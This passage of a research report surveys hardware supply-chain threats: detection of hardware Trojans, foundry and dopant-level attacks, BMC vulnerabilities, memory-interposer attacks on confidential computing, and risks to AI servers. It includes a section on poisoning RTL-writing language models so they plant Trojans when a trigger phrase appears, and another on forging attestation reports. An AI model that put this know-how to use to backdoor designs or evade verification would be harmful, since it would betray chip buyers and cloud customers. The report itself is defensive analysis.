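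The guarantee covers only the properties that engineers specified, and the bounded form checks those properties for only k steps. A Trojan that counts to a billion before acting will usually act after that limit. Popryho and colleagues add that proofs take a great deal of computation on industrial blocks with many registers, and that a failed proof may leave engineers with a large region of logic to search by hand.

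Equivalence checking uses similar mathematics to compare the RTL with the netlist. The checker pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then uses a solver to search for an input that would make the logic feeding the two registers give different results. If no such input exists for any pair, the netlist does what the RTL does. This is the main defence against a corrupted synthesis tool. Engineers commonly run the check with the chip's test mode switched off, so they need a separate run for logic that is active only in test mode.

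### Detectors that fail on large designs

Researchers have also trained software to recognise Trojans. One family of detectors represents the netlist as a graph, with wires as points and gates as the connections between them, and learns from examples which patterns are suspicious. These detectors don't need a clean copy for comparison, so they would appeal to a buyer of third-party IP.

Popryho and colleagues tested whether three of these detectors work at realistic scale. They trained the detectors on Trust-Hub, a public collection of small circuits with known Trojans, then inserted Trojan-like patterns into seven much larger designs. The smallest design had 30,000 points and 184,000 connections, and the largest had 1.78 million points and 9.68 million connections.

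HW2VEC, which uses an established graph-learning model called GNN4TJ, detected some rare logic in the smallest design but did not correctly identify the trigger. On the rarest 1% of wires, it did no better than chance from the second design onwards, and it could not process the four largest designs. Netwise processed every file but lost sensitivity on those four. NetVGE did best, with 49% to 70% accuracy, but it highlighted parts of the affected region without pinpointing the trigger. A trigger and its payload can be many gates apart, and a detector that splits a large design into pieces to save memory may cut the path between them.

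The payloads were harmless stand-ins, which made the test harder because detectors had no damaging behaviour to recognise. However, the netlists were smaller than production netlists, which often have tens of millions of gates, and this made the test easier. The researchers had little reason to exaggerate the failures, because their own group developed both Netwise and NetVGE.

### Why newer AI detectors report much better scores

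*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that combines a language model with a library of about 28,000 papers and a set of open-source chip-design tools. In July 2026 the Russian security news site SecurityLab.ru reported on the tool and announced in its headline that hardware backdoors were finished. The widely repeated figure of 87.73% is the share of correct factual claims in the tool's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a measure of how many Trojans it finds.

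VeriChat's Trojan detection was demonstrated once, on a small encryption block in which the team had planted a Trojan that leaks the key through a status light. VeriChat first found no syntax errors in the code. It then identified seven more storage cells than the block needed, wrote a simulation that set off the trigger, and reported a formal proof of the leak. These sensible steps took a user without specialist knowledge through work that normally requires an expert. But one of the extra cells was named "trojan_armed", which could have given the Trojan away. In the formal proof, the solver reported a violation at step 1, although the trigger needs three bytes in succession, so it may have started from a state the real circuit could not reach. The simulation is better evidence that the leak was real.

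*TrojanLoC* used a far larger test. It had GPT-4.1 add Trojans to about 4,000 clean designs, and removed comments and variable names that would give a Trojan away. Its detector scored 0.99 on F1, which combines how many Trojans a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. On the same data, GNN4TJ had an accuracy of 0.27, and simply asking the general-purpose model GPT-4o gave 0.94. However, each design has only one module, and the average length is only about 110 lines. The training and test examples also came from the same generator, so a detector could score well by learning how GPT-4.1 writes Trojans.

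About 80% of the designs in that set contain a Trojan, so a program that flagged every design would have an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.89. An older detector, TrojanSAINT, scored practically the same in the comparison. In real use, nearly all designs are presumably clean, so most alarms are false. For example, if one block in 1,000 has a Trojan, and a detector catches 99% of Trojans but wrongly flags 5% of clean blocks, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false.

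False alarms can be a serious problem. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams in a 2025 contest run by the EDA company Cadence correctly cleared only 70% of the Trojan-free netlists. The paper's own program, which uses hand-written rules, cleared 19 of 20 and detected the Trojan in all 40 infected netlists. It did well because the contest used ten Trojan types that the organisers had published, and the rules describe the shapes those types leave in a netlist. The method is therefore good for finding known Trojans, but an attacker would design a new one.

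Much of the field has the same problem with its data. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) built a suite of circuits containing Trojans to let researchers compare methods fairly, and Trust-Hub became the usual source of training and test examples. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) argues that the accuracy of learned detectors depends entirely on that training data, and recasts benchmarking as a game of hide-and-seek. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) also questioned whether the suite can produce meaningful results.

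A reviewer may also do well because a clean copy is available for comparison. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 flaws that the organisers of hacking competitions had planted in an open-source security chip. The models found 75% to 83% of the flaws when they could see the differences from the original design or look up the original code. The researchers then rewrote parts of the code without changing its function and added harmless differences. Accuracy fell by half at the lightest setting and by 78.6% at the heaviest. The higher results are relevant to a company watching for insiders, because it always has the previous version, while the lower results are closer to what a buyer of an unfamiliar IP block faces.

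Stronger models have not solved this. Peng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 413 flaws planted in real open-source blocks. The models had to detect, classify, locate and repair each flaw. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 59.83 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, 91%, but scored under 5 out of 100 for locating the faulty lines. Gemini repaired 98% of the flaws when it was given their location, their type and the security requirement they broke, so finding the fault was the hard part. The flaws were mostly one-line weaknesses, not Trojans with rare triggers. A Trojan adds more code that a model could notice, but its author tries to make that code look innocent.

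### What changes when AI writes the RTL

An AI model that writes RTL is in effect another design tool that can be corrupted. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into its training data can teach it to insert a Trojan when a request contains a certain phrase, and to write normal code otherwise. The engineer who makes the request writes no malicious code and may not find the phrase suspicious.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) presents a defence that works while the model is generating code, without retraining it. The defence held up on models of up to 14 billion parameters when 1% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. It assumes that attackers will hide the trigger phrase in parts of the request that don't describe the circuit's function. An attacker who puts the phrase among the functional requirements could get around it, and the paper leaves that case to future work. *RTLGuard*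 (2026) instead tries to clean the poisoned model while keeping its ability to write working code.

AI also makes Trojans easier to write. GPT-4.1 produced more than 17,000 infected designs for *TrojanLoC*, and Popryho and colleagues used a language model to draft their library of triggers and payloads. Both groups did this for research, but an attacker could use a language model to produce many variants and keep those that a known detector misses. The attacker would still need access to the design.

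AI models can also introduce security flaws when nobody is malicious. *RTLGuard* cites studies in which AI-written RTL passed its functional tests but violated security properties, and notes that the standard benchmarks for models that write RTL measure function and design quality, not security. Peng and colleagues found the same gap in repairs. For all nine models, more patches passed the functional tests than the security tests (42% and 28% with Claude Opus 5.5). A deliberate flaw can pass as one of these mistakes, and a reviewer can't ask a human author why a strange line is there.

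AI could help reviewers most by making formal methods easier to use. Writing properties takes scarce expertise, but a language model can draft hundreds of them. A bad draft may waste time, but engineers can check any reported violation by replaying the solver's input sequence in a simulator. A successful proof calls for more caution, because the model may have written a property too weak to exclude the attack. That risk is greatest if the company uses the same model to write the RTL and its properties, because a poisoned model could omit the property that its Trojan violates.

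## How can a backdoor be added while a chip is being made?

Even if every designer is honest and the layout file matches the specification exactly, the foundry's staff could still make a chip that differs from the file, since they have both the file and the machines that turn it into silicon. But the file shows them only shapes, without the signal names a designer sees, and they can't enlarge the chip or slow it down much without the customer noticing.

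### What someone at the foundry could change

The most visible change is to add gates. Design software leaves gaps between cells to make room for wires, and *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports that working cells typically occupy only 60% to 70% of the area. The software fills the gaps with filler cells that compute nothing, so an attacker could replace these with working gates without moving anything else. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides the attacker's job into finding space, connecting the new gates to each other, and connecting them to a wire that matters for security. The altered chip differs from the layout file in both the transistor layers and the wiring above them, so an inspector who photographed every layer and compared it with the file would probably find the added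 gates.

Changing only the wiring is harder to notice because it adds no transistors. A cut or rerouted wire could disable a permission check, for instance. But metal wires show up well under an electron microscope. A rewired circuit with no trigger also misbehaves all the time, so ordinary tests may catch it.

An attacker can replace one standard cell with another of the same width from the same library, such as one that gives the opposite output, without changing the wiring between cells. Some pairs of cells with opposite functions look the same in electron-microscope images, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*.

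The hardest change to see is in the doping. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so foundries dope it with small amounts of other elements, making some regions rich in electrons (n-type) and others short of them (p-type). A transistor depends on how these regions meet, so someone who implants the wrong type in part of a transistor can leave it permanently connected or disconnected without changing its outline or any of the wires above it.

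### Dopant-level Trojans

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 paper by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, showed that such small changes could be useful to an attacker. The main target was a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption software uses random numbers as keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can decrypt the messages.

The generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting an internal value with an internal key. Both are normally unpredictable, so an attacker has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing the result. The Trojan fixes the whole key and all but n bits of the value, which raises the attacker's chance to one in 2ⁿ. If n is 32, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all. The numbers still look random to someone who doesn't know the fixed bits, because encryption scrambles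 the internal value. In an extended version of the paper (2014), Becker and colleagues report that the output passed the standard US government tests for randomness at n = 32.

The change affects only the storage cells that hold the key and the value, and only four of the 32 transistors in each cell. At n = 32, that comes to 224 cells and about 900 transistors, with no added gates or wires. The generator tests itself whenever the chip starts, but it compares only a 32-bit checksum of its output with the expected one. An attacker can use simulation to look for fixed bits that give the right checksum. Intel had left out the usual test connections to stop people from reading secrets through them, so the self-test was the only check on this circuit.

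In its second example, the group altered a circuit built to resist eavesdropping on its power consumption. In simulation, the altered circuit leaked its key through the power supply to anyone who knew what to look for, but common eavesdropping methods worked no better than before.

These results come from layouts and simulations, not from manufactured Trojans. The physical change is realistic, though, because some companies already use misleading doping to stop competitors from copying their circuits. The attacker needed to know exactly how the generator worked and tested itself, and Becker and colleagues chose this target partly because Intel had published those details. The method also suits few targets, because a circuit stuck at a fixed value has no trigger to hide the change, and most circuits altered this way would fail their tests.

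Inspection can detect this kind of change, although Becker and colleagues considered it practically invisible. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) took apart a chip that used the same principle and distinguished all the relevant doping combinations with an electron microscope. However, they had to photograph the layer just above the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

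### A2, an analogue trigger

A conventional digital trigger that counts rare events needs dozens of gates, which take up space and draw power. Yang and colleagues replaced the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire changes value, a little charge enters the capacitor, then steadily leaks away. Normal programs change that wire so rarely that the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to change it rapidly and repeatedly fills the capacitor faster than it leaks, which triggers the backdoor. The backdoor then overwrites the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor.

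They built this into the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had it manufactured on a 65-nanometre process. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it. The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, while a digital version of the same idea needed 91 cells. The team estimated that the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The processor drew 16 to 24 milliwatts when running the benchmarks. The measurements varied by about three microwatts, so a tester measuring total power would have been unlikely to notice the trigger.

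A2 is the best evidence that a change made at a foundry can be small, well hidden and powerful at once. But the researchers had generated the layout themselves, so they knew which shapes performed which function. They acknowledge that a design house would have this knowledge, and that a foundry employee would have a harder job. They partly addressed this gap by finding the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, using test programs that made the bit change at known moments. The attacker also needs an accomplice who can run a program on the finished machine.

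Yang and colleagues expected a modern Intel or AMD processor to offer more places to hide such a Trojan. They also expected its trigger to be harder to control, because these processors have several copies of many circuits and a program can't easily choose which copy it uses. They did not test either prediction.

### Adding a Trojan to a finished layout

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, asked how long it would take an attacker who had only the layout to add a Trojan. They designed a 65-nanometre chip with four encryption circuits, two using the common AES standard and two using a lighter cipher called PRESENT. Acting as attackers, they then added a Trojan to each circuit with a standard feature of commercial design software that lets engineers make late corrections without redoing the whole layout.

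The Trojans leak the encryption key through the chip's power consumption. When an encryption finishes and the circuit goes idle, the Trojan draws one of four amounts of power, each representing two bits of the key. A 128-bit key therefore takes 64 readings. The encryption still gives correct answers, so tests that check only the answers would not reveal the Trojans.

The software work took 1 hour and 11 minutes:

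- 17 minutes to recover a netlist from the layout
- 48 minutes to estimate the chip's speed and power use
- 6 minutes to add all four Trojans

Rebuilding the layout with the Trojans included would have taken over six hours. The researchers had the chip manufactured and reported that the attack succeeded on all 25 samples.

That success came under favourable conditions. The bench test read back eight known key bits from each circuit while the other three were switched off. On a busy server processor, billions of other transistors would add noise to the measurement. Anyone collecting the key would also need equipment close enough to measure the chip's power use, which in a data centre probably means physical access.

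The 71 minutes also exclude the time needed to find the target. Perez and Pagliarini designed the chip, so they already knew where everything was. They assume that an attacker can recognise an encryption circuit in the layout. This is plausible for AES, which repeats the same structure many times, but they concede that PRESENT would be harder to spot.

### What stands in the attacker's way

**Understanding the layout.** The foundry usually supplies the standard cells or licenses another company to supply them, so its staff can identify individual gates. Software can then recover the connections between them, but not the names the designers gave them. Without those names, an attacker has to work out which of a very large number of storage cells holds a privilege bit or a key. All three research groups knew their target in advance, from public documents or because they had made the design,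 so none had to find it in an unfamiliar commercial processor. An accomplice at the design house could solve this problem by handing over the netlist. Split manufacturing, in which a second factory adds some of the wiring, is meant to make the layout harder to understand.

Signals on a chip have to arrive within one clock cycle, and anything attached to a wire slows its signal slightly. A2 added about 1.2 picoseconds to the wire it monitored, which is negligible in a cycle of some 4,000 picoseconds. Perez and Pagliarini had less time to spare in their fast PRESENT circuit, where the Trojan used up part of a 20-picosecond safety margin. Their fast AES circuit had so little free space nearby that the software scattered the Trojan's cells. With the cells scattered, the steps in the Trojan's power signal were about 60 microamps instead of the planned 200, and they varied more from chip to chip.

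An attacker normally cannot make a trial batch, so the Trojan has to work the first time. Yang and colleagues found that simulation predicted fairly well how many times the wire had to switch to set off their trigger, but one version stayed active only about a quarter as long as simulated. A Trojan that is too sensitive could go off during testing, and one that makes more chips fail would lower the yield (the share of chips that work), which foundries watch closely.

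**Meeting the schedule.** Turning a layout file into finished chips usually takes three months, according to Trippel and colleagues, but an insider can edit the file only during the shorter period when staff are preparing it for production. The 71-minute result suggests that the editing itself would fit. Analysing speed and power takes longer on a bigger chip, although an attacker can shorten the analysis by accepting a Trojan that is easier to detect. The search for the target is probably the main constraint, and nobody has timed it on a large commercial design. Chip companies often send a corrected layout after testing the first chips, and the insider would then have to make the change again.

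Perez and Pagliarini argue that a single foundry employee could add a backdoor without accomplices, because colleagues would process the altered file as usual. This is true only if nobody compares the file with the original. That comparison is difficult because foundries also make legitimate changes to the files they receive, such as adding small pieces of metal to even out the layers, and a reviewer would have to distinguish those changes from a malicious one.

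### One insider, a tampered file or a dishonest foundry

These obstacles don't affect every attacker equally. An employee with access to the files could add gates or swap cells, and the normal production process would build those changes into the chips. But that person can't easily influence later steps or which chips go to which customer. A process engineer without file access has cruder options, such as changing the strength of an implant, which affects every transistor that receives it. Researchers have proposed using this to make chips wear out early, but Becker and colleagues point out that the attacker could not predict when they would fail.

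An outsider who intercepts the layout file could make the same edits as the employee, but might know less about the foundry's cells. This is mainly a computer-security problem. *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, from Intelligence Community News, reports that the NSA's August 2026 threat catalogue sorts attacks on custom chips into 18 categories, including IT systems. If the customer digitally signs the file and the foundry checks the signature on arrival, a change made in transit will be obvious. The signature doesn't protect against edits made after that check.

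Staff at a mask shop, which comes between design and fabrication, receive the pattern for each layer they make and could alter it. Adding a gate requires matching changes to several masks, while a doping change may need changes only to the implant masks. Inspectors normally compare a finished mask with the file it was made from, so they have a good chance of noticing a change made only to the mask. If someone changed the file first, the mask will match it and pass inspection.

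A wholly dishonest foundry does not face most of these limits. It can run trial batches, spend weeks studying the layout, falsify its own inspection records and give the customer clean samples while altering the rest of the chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* considers practical defences impossible against an attacker with no restrictions, and therefore studies only cell swaps. However, the foundry's management would need everyone who took part to stay silent.

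Rekhi and colleagues still rate a malicious designer as the greater danger. On their scale, a plot involving every relevant party scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. They give two reasons. The much stronger one is that designers know the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger. The three demonstrations support this, since each relied on a designer's knowledge or detailed public documents. The other reason is that a manufacturer has to insert extra hardware, which makes the Trojan easier to detect, but that doesn't hold for swapped cells or altered doping.

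### Packaging, testing and key loading

Many server processors and AI chips now combine several dies, often called chiplets, in one package. The dies may come from different design companies and foundries, and the silicon base that connects them from yet another supplier. In *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design*, a talk given while he worked at Microsoft, Leef (2022) listed such designs as a source of new ways to attack a chip. A buyer who inspected only the main processor die would miss a Trojan in another die. If the dies accept each other's messages without checking them, a compromised minor part could affect the whole package.

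Testing is critical even though a tester can't easily add circuitry, because it is the stage where Rekhi and colleagues say somebody should catch a Trojan.

Someone who copies a chip's secret keys while loading them can later defeat remote attestation. The chip would still match its layout, so even a perfect inspection of the silicon would not reveal the theft.

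## What can someone with access to a data centre do to its hardware?

A server can be compromised even if its processor left the factory exactly as designed. People can reach the finished machine through deliveries and spare parts, during hands-on maintenance, or over the network that administrators use to manage it. Unlike most foundry employees, they often know whose machine it is.

### Deliveries and spare parts

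Carriers, warehouse staff, distributors and resellers can reach every part of a server before delivery, usually with nobody from the buyer present. The NSA took advantage of this when it intercepted hardware in transit.

Spare parts arrive by the same route for the rest of the server's life and go into machines that have already passed the buyer's checks. The technician who fits a doctored part may be honest. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, which a spy could also use.

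Parts other than the processor can also be doctored. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the head of the network-security company runZero, describes an internal connection between a server's management controller (BMC) and its network cards, power supplies and GPUs. The BMC requests a description from each part without checking anything except that the part is plugged in. A counterfeit or second-hand part could therefore send a malformed reply that exploits a bug in the BMC's software.

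### Hands-on maintenance

Who can open a server depends on who runs the data centre. At a large cloud company, its own technicians do much of the hardware work, and vendor engineers or contractors come in for some repairs. In a colocation site, where companies rent space for servers they own, the site's operator controls the doors and the power, and may supply staff who swap parts on a tenant's instructions. A customer who rents a server rather than space may not know who any of these people are.

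Someone with the case open can replace parts, rewrite firmware, or fit a device between two parts. The memory sockets are a convenient place for one because memory modules are made to be removed, and a technician handling them would not look suspicious.

### Why the management controller is a powerful target

Remote management doesn't require a visit to the data centre. The operator's administrators and any contractors who run its servers normally have remote access, and a vendor's support engineers may get it temporarily. Attackers can also get in with a stolen password or through a flaw in the BMC's software.

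Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013) warned that a baseboard management controller (BMC) has almost complete control of a server's hardware, and that its activity is practically invisible to the owner. According to Moore, the BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the server's own software, and stops only when someone cuts that power. A single login gives control of the keyboard, the screen, the power button and the disk the server starts from, and allows firmware updates.

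On some models, the BMC can read and write part of the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

Like other firmware implants, malicious code in a BMC can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. A firmware update may not remove it either, because the BMC reports its own firmware version and the malicious code can falsify it. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE servers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command.

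On many servers, a program with administrator rights can also command the BMC without a password, because the internal channel between them does not check who sent a command. This is a particular risk with bare-metal rental, where one customer at a time rents the whole machine. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* describes how researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented such a server from IBM, put a backdoor in one of its microcontrollers, and returned it for other customers to use. Moore notes that bare-metal providers now disable the internal channel.

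A flaw in BMC firmware can also affect many servers at once, since operators tend to buy the same models in bulk. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security researchers report finding 18 flaws in data-centre BMC firmware and writing nine working exploits.

### What runZero found in August 2026

On 6 August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that Moore had disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from companies including HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Huawei. It said 86,000 BMCs were exposed to the internet and 54% of them had at least one of the flaws.

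Moore's own slides give somewhat different figures: 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories to eight vendors. Only 23 of the findings were rated critical or high, so "more than a dozen" is a reasonable summary of the serious ones. The slides list about 83,000 exposed BMCs, slightly fewer than the press figure.

The most useful measure in the slides is how many devices an attacker could take over without a password.

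| Where the devices are | Devices in the sample | Open to takeover through older flaws | Including the new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 125,430 | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Inside corporate networks | 130,448 | 8.3% | 29.2% |

The internet sample includes nearly 28,000 probable decoys, which security researchers set up to attract attackers. Without them, the 22.9% would be close to 30%, about the same as inside corporate networks.

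Most of the 123 findings are useful only to someone who has already logged in. Four combinations of flaws, affecting three vendors' firmware, gave administrator access without credentials. Getting from the BMC into the server's own system was harder, and Moore marks that step as only partly demonstrated or not established for some models. The counts don't show how many of the exposed machines are in large data centres, whose operators have the staff to keep BMCs off the internet.

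runZero sells software that finds such devices, so large numbers are good for its business. But a separate count supports the scale of the problem. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) relays a survey by the company Lava, which found 36,872 exposed interfaces using IPMI, the older standard protocol for managing servers. Of these, 24,650 gave strangers a scrambled form of an account's password, which an attacker can test guesses against without being locked out. Moore's main scan found 24,129 with the same weakness. Researchers published it in 2013, and no firmware update can remove it because the standard requires the behaviour. The operator has to turn the protocol off.

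Moore's search was also quick. It covered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and made heavy use of language models, which processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a month. Attackers can buy access to similar models.

Vendors can repair many of the new flaws, and runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to install updates and keep management interfaces off the public internet. A separate management network gives only partial protection because, as runZero points out, the BMC and the server are one physical machine, so an intruder in one may be able to cross to the other inside the case. In September, runZero's todb (2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware that several server makers build on, in another post, *Lights Out*.

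### The 2025 attacks on encrypted memory

Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the people who run the machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on a modern AI server it covers a model's weights (the numbers set during training), users' prompts and the generated text. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that broke this protection with cheap equipment.

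All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Everything passing through it is encrypted, but the encryption has a weakness. The processor computes

C = E_K(a, m)

where m is the data, a is its address in memory, K is a secret key and C is the encrypted result. If the same data goes to the same address twice, C is the same both times. An observer who knows what some of the data looks like can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to real ones. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

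Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers included a value in the encryption that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. Intel discontinued that design, partly because it slowed the machine down. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped this protection from the server version to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

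| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

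In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed the memory traffic. Underhill (2025) reports in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that they extracted cryptographic keys directly from that traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM at between $50 and $1,000.

Battering RAM also interfered with the traffic. Its interposer made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so a request for permitted data reached protected data. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used about $10 of equipment, and the chip makers responded with firmware defences. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, explains that Battering RAM gets past those defences by creating the false addresses while the machine is running. KU Leuven, whose researchers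 developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says maintenance staff or a government agency could carry it out without leaving a trace.

TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their attack also required control of the server's operating system, to steer the data they wanted through the one memory channel they were watching. A data centre's operator already has that control, but a visiting repair engineer usually does not.

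The group extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With it they could sign a report falsely stating that any program was running under protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection. To do this, they presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, without having to break into the GPU.

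The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator who copied a key this way would have no reason to disclose it, and the customer would still see a valid attestation report.

### What the chip makers reply, and what it means for customers

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) says that they fall outside the protection offered by its server memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it will not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position for newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

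The companies have a point, because they had published the exclusion and encrypted memory still makes it much harder for an administrator working only through software to read a customer's data. But many people understood the promise more broadly. The TU Graz abstract lists snooping on the memory connection among the threats that confidential computing was meant to stop, and KU Leuven describes the technology as shielding data even from the cloud provider.

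Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that confidential computing separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Customers are buying that separation, but if the chip maker does not cover physical attacks, the company running the chip becomes responsible for part of its security again. Bellemare's *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) made this point before the 2025 attacks. It described how some blockchain projects relied on cloud providers to guard the hardware, even though they had adopted the technology to avoid trusting any one company.

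A customer who rents machines in someone else's building therefore has to trust the operator, and also the landlord if the operator rents its space. The customer is better protected against individual employees than against the company. To carry out TEE.fail, a lone contractor would need an administrator's help, whereas the operator can order both people to do their parts. A careful operator with guarded buildings lowers the risk considerably, as *TEE Anchor* also argues.

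Guarding one site well does not prevent forged reports, however. Keysight warns that a key stolen from one machine can undermine trust in others. Suppose a customer accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could buy one, extract its key in a private workshop, and use the key to forge reports for an unprotected machine elsewhere. The customer's data would then go to that machine, where the real data centre's physical security could not protect it. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says that owners can show which platforms are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. Some services have started to accept only machines in known locations.

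Software attacks can also expose these keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 paper, describes a software attack that extracted the secret from which EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, derives its attestation key. The attack required no physical access to the hardware, so restricting entry to the data centre would not have prevented it.

### How these attacks compare with a foundry Trojan

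| | Foundry Trojan | Memory interposer | Compromised BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Access to production files and detailed knowledge of the chip | Under €50 to about $1,000, plus access to the machine | Sometimes only a network connection |
| **Machines reached** | Every chip made from the altered file | One per device, though a stolen key can vouch for others | Potentially a whole fleet |
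| **Traces** | Permanent but very hard to see | Visible while fitted, possibly none afterwards | Altered firmware or settings, which the BMC may conceal |
| **Repair** | Replace the chips | Remove the device and stop trusting stolen keys; the weakness remains | Update the firmware or replace the controller |

**Cost.** Nobody has published a price for a foundry Trojan in a commercial processor, but expertise and inside help would probably cost more than the equipment. An interposer takes skill to build, but an attacker who fails can try again at little expense. Equipment prices make the attack look easier than it is because they leave out the cost of recruiting someone who can open the right server, which is close to zero for an operator spying on its own customers.

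A Trojan added at the foundry spreads to many machines with no further work, but someone has to visit each server to fit an interposer. Even if each one took only ten minutes, fitting 10,000 servers would take more than 1,600 hours and give colleagues thousands of chances to notice. An attacker who wants to watch a whole data centre would therefore do better to target the BMCs, while one who only needs to forge attestation reports may need to open just one machine.

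A technician can spot an interposer by looking at the memory sockets, but only while it is installed. After the attacker removes it, an inspector would find an unaltered server and no sign that the key had been copied. An attacker can't remove a foundry Trojan, but finding it may mean destroying the chip. Investigators can check for a BMC implant by reading the firmware chip directly instead of relying on what the BMC reports.

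**Ease of repair.** Removing an interposer ends that intrusion, but every similar server remains vulnerable to the same kind of attack. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates cannot fix Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. Intel offers a partial defence on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, a mode that checks whether memory contents have been altered. Intel says this mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM but does not claim that the mode stops an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

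Attacks at the hosting stage therefore suit someone who wants a particular customer's data and either owns the machine or can get near it. A foundry Trojan would make more sense for a government that wants lasting access to many machines it can't visit.

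## What could tampered hardware do to an AI system?

Someone who controls the hardware of an AI server could copy the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or users' data, change the model's answers, disable the machines, or falsify the records that people use to monitor them. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all four, mostly by attacking genuine hardware after installation. The evidence for Trojans built into AI chips comes from small image-recognition models.

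### Copying data, disabling machines and falsifying records

The 2025 attacks on encrypted memory broke the protection that covers weights and users' prompts. Copying a whole model through a Trojan inside a chip would be difficult because models are so large. The Trojan that Perez and Pagliarini built leaks two bits at a time, so an attacker would need 400 billion readings to copy a model with 100 billion one-byte weights, compared with 64 readings for a 128-bit encryption key. A thief would do better to steal a key that protects the weights and get the encrypted file some other way. Users' data is easier to leak than weights, since a conversation may be only a few thousand characters long.

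A Trojan can disable a machine by halting the chip, and an intruder in the management controller (BMC) can do it by turning off the power. An attacker can also ruin a model while the machine keeps running. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000. It causes electrical interference that changes bits in parts of memory the attacker's program has not accessed.

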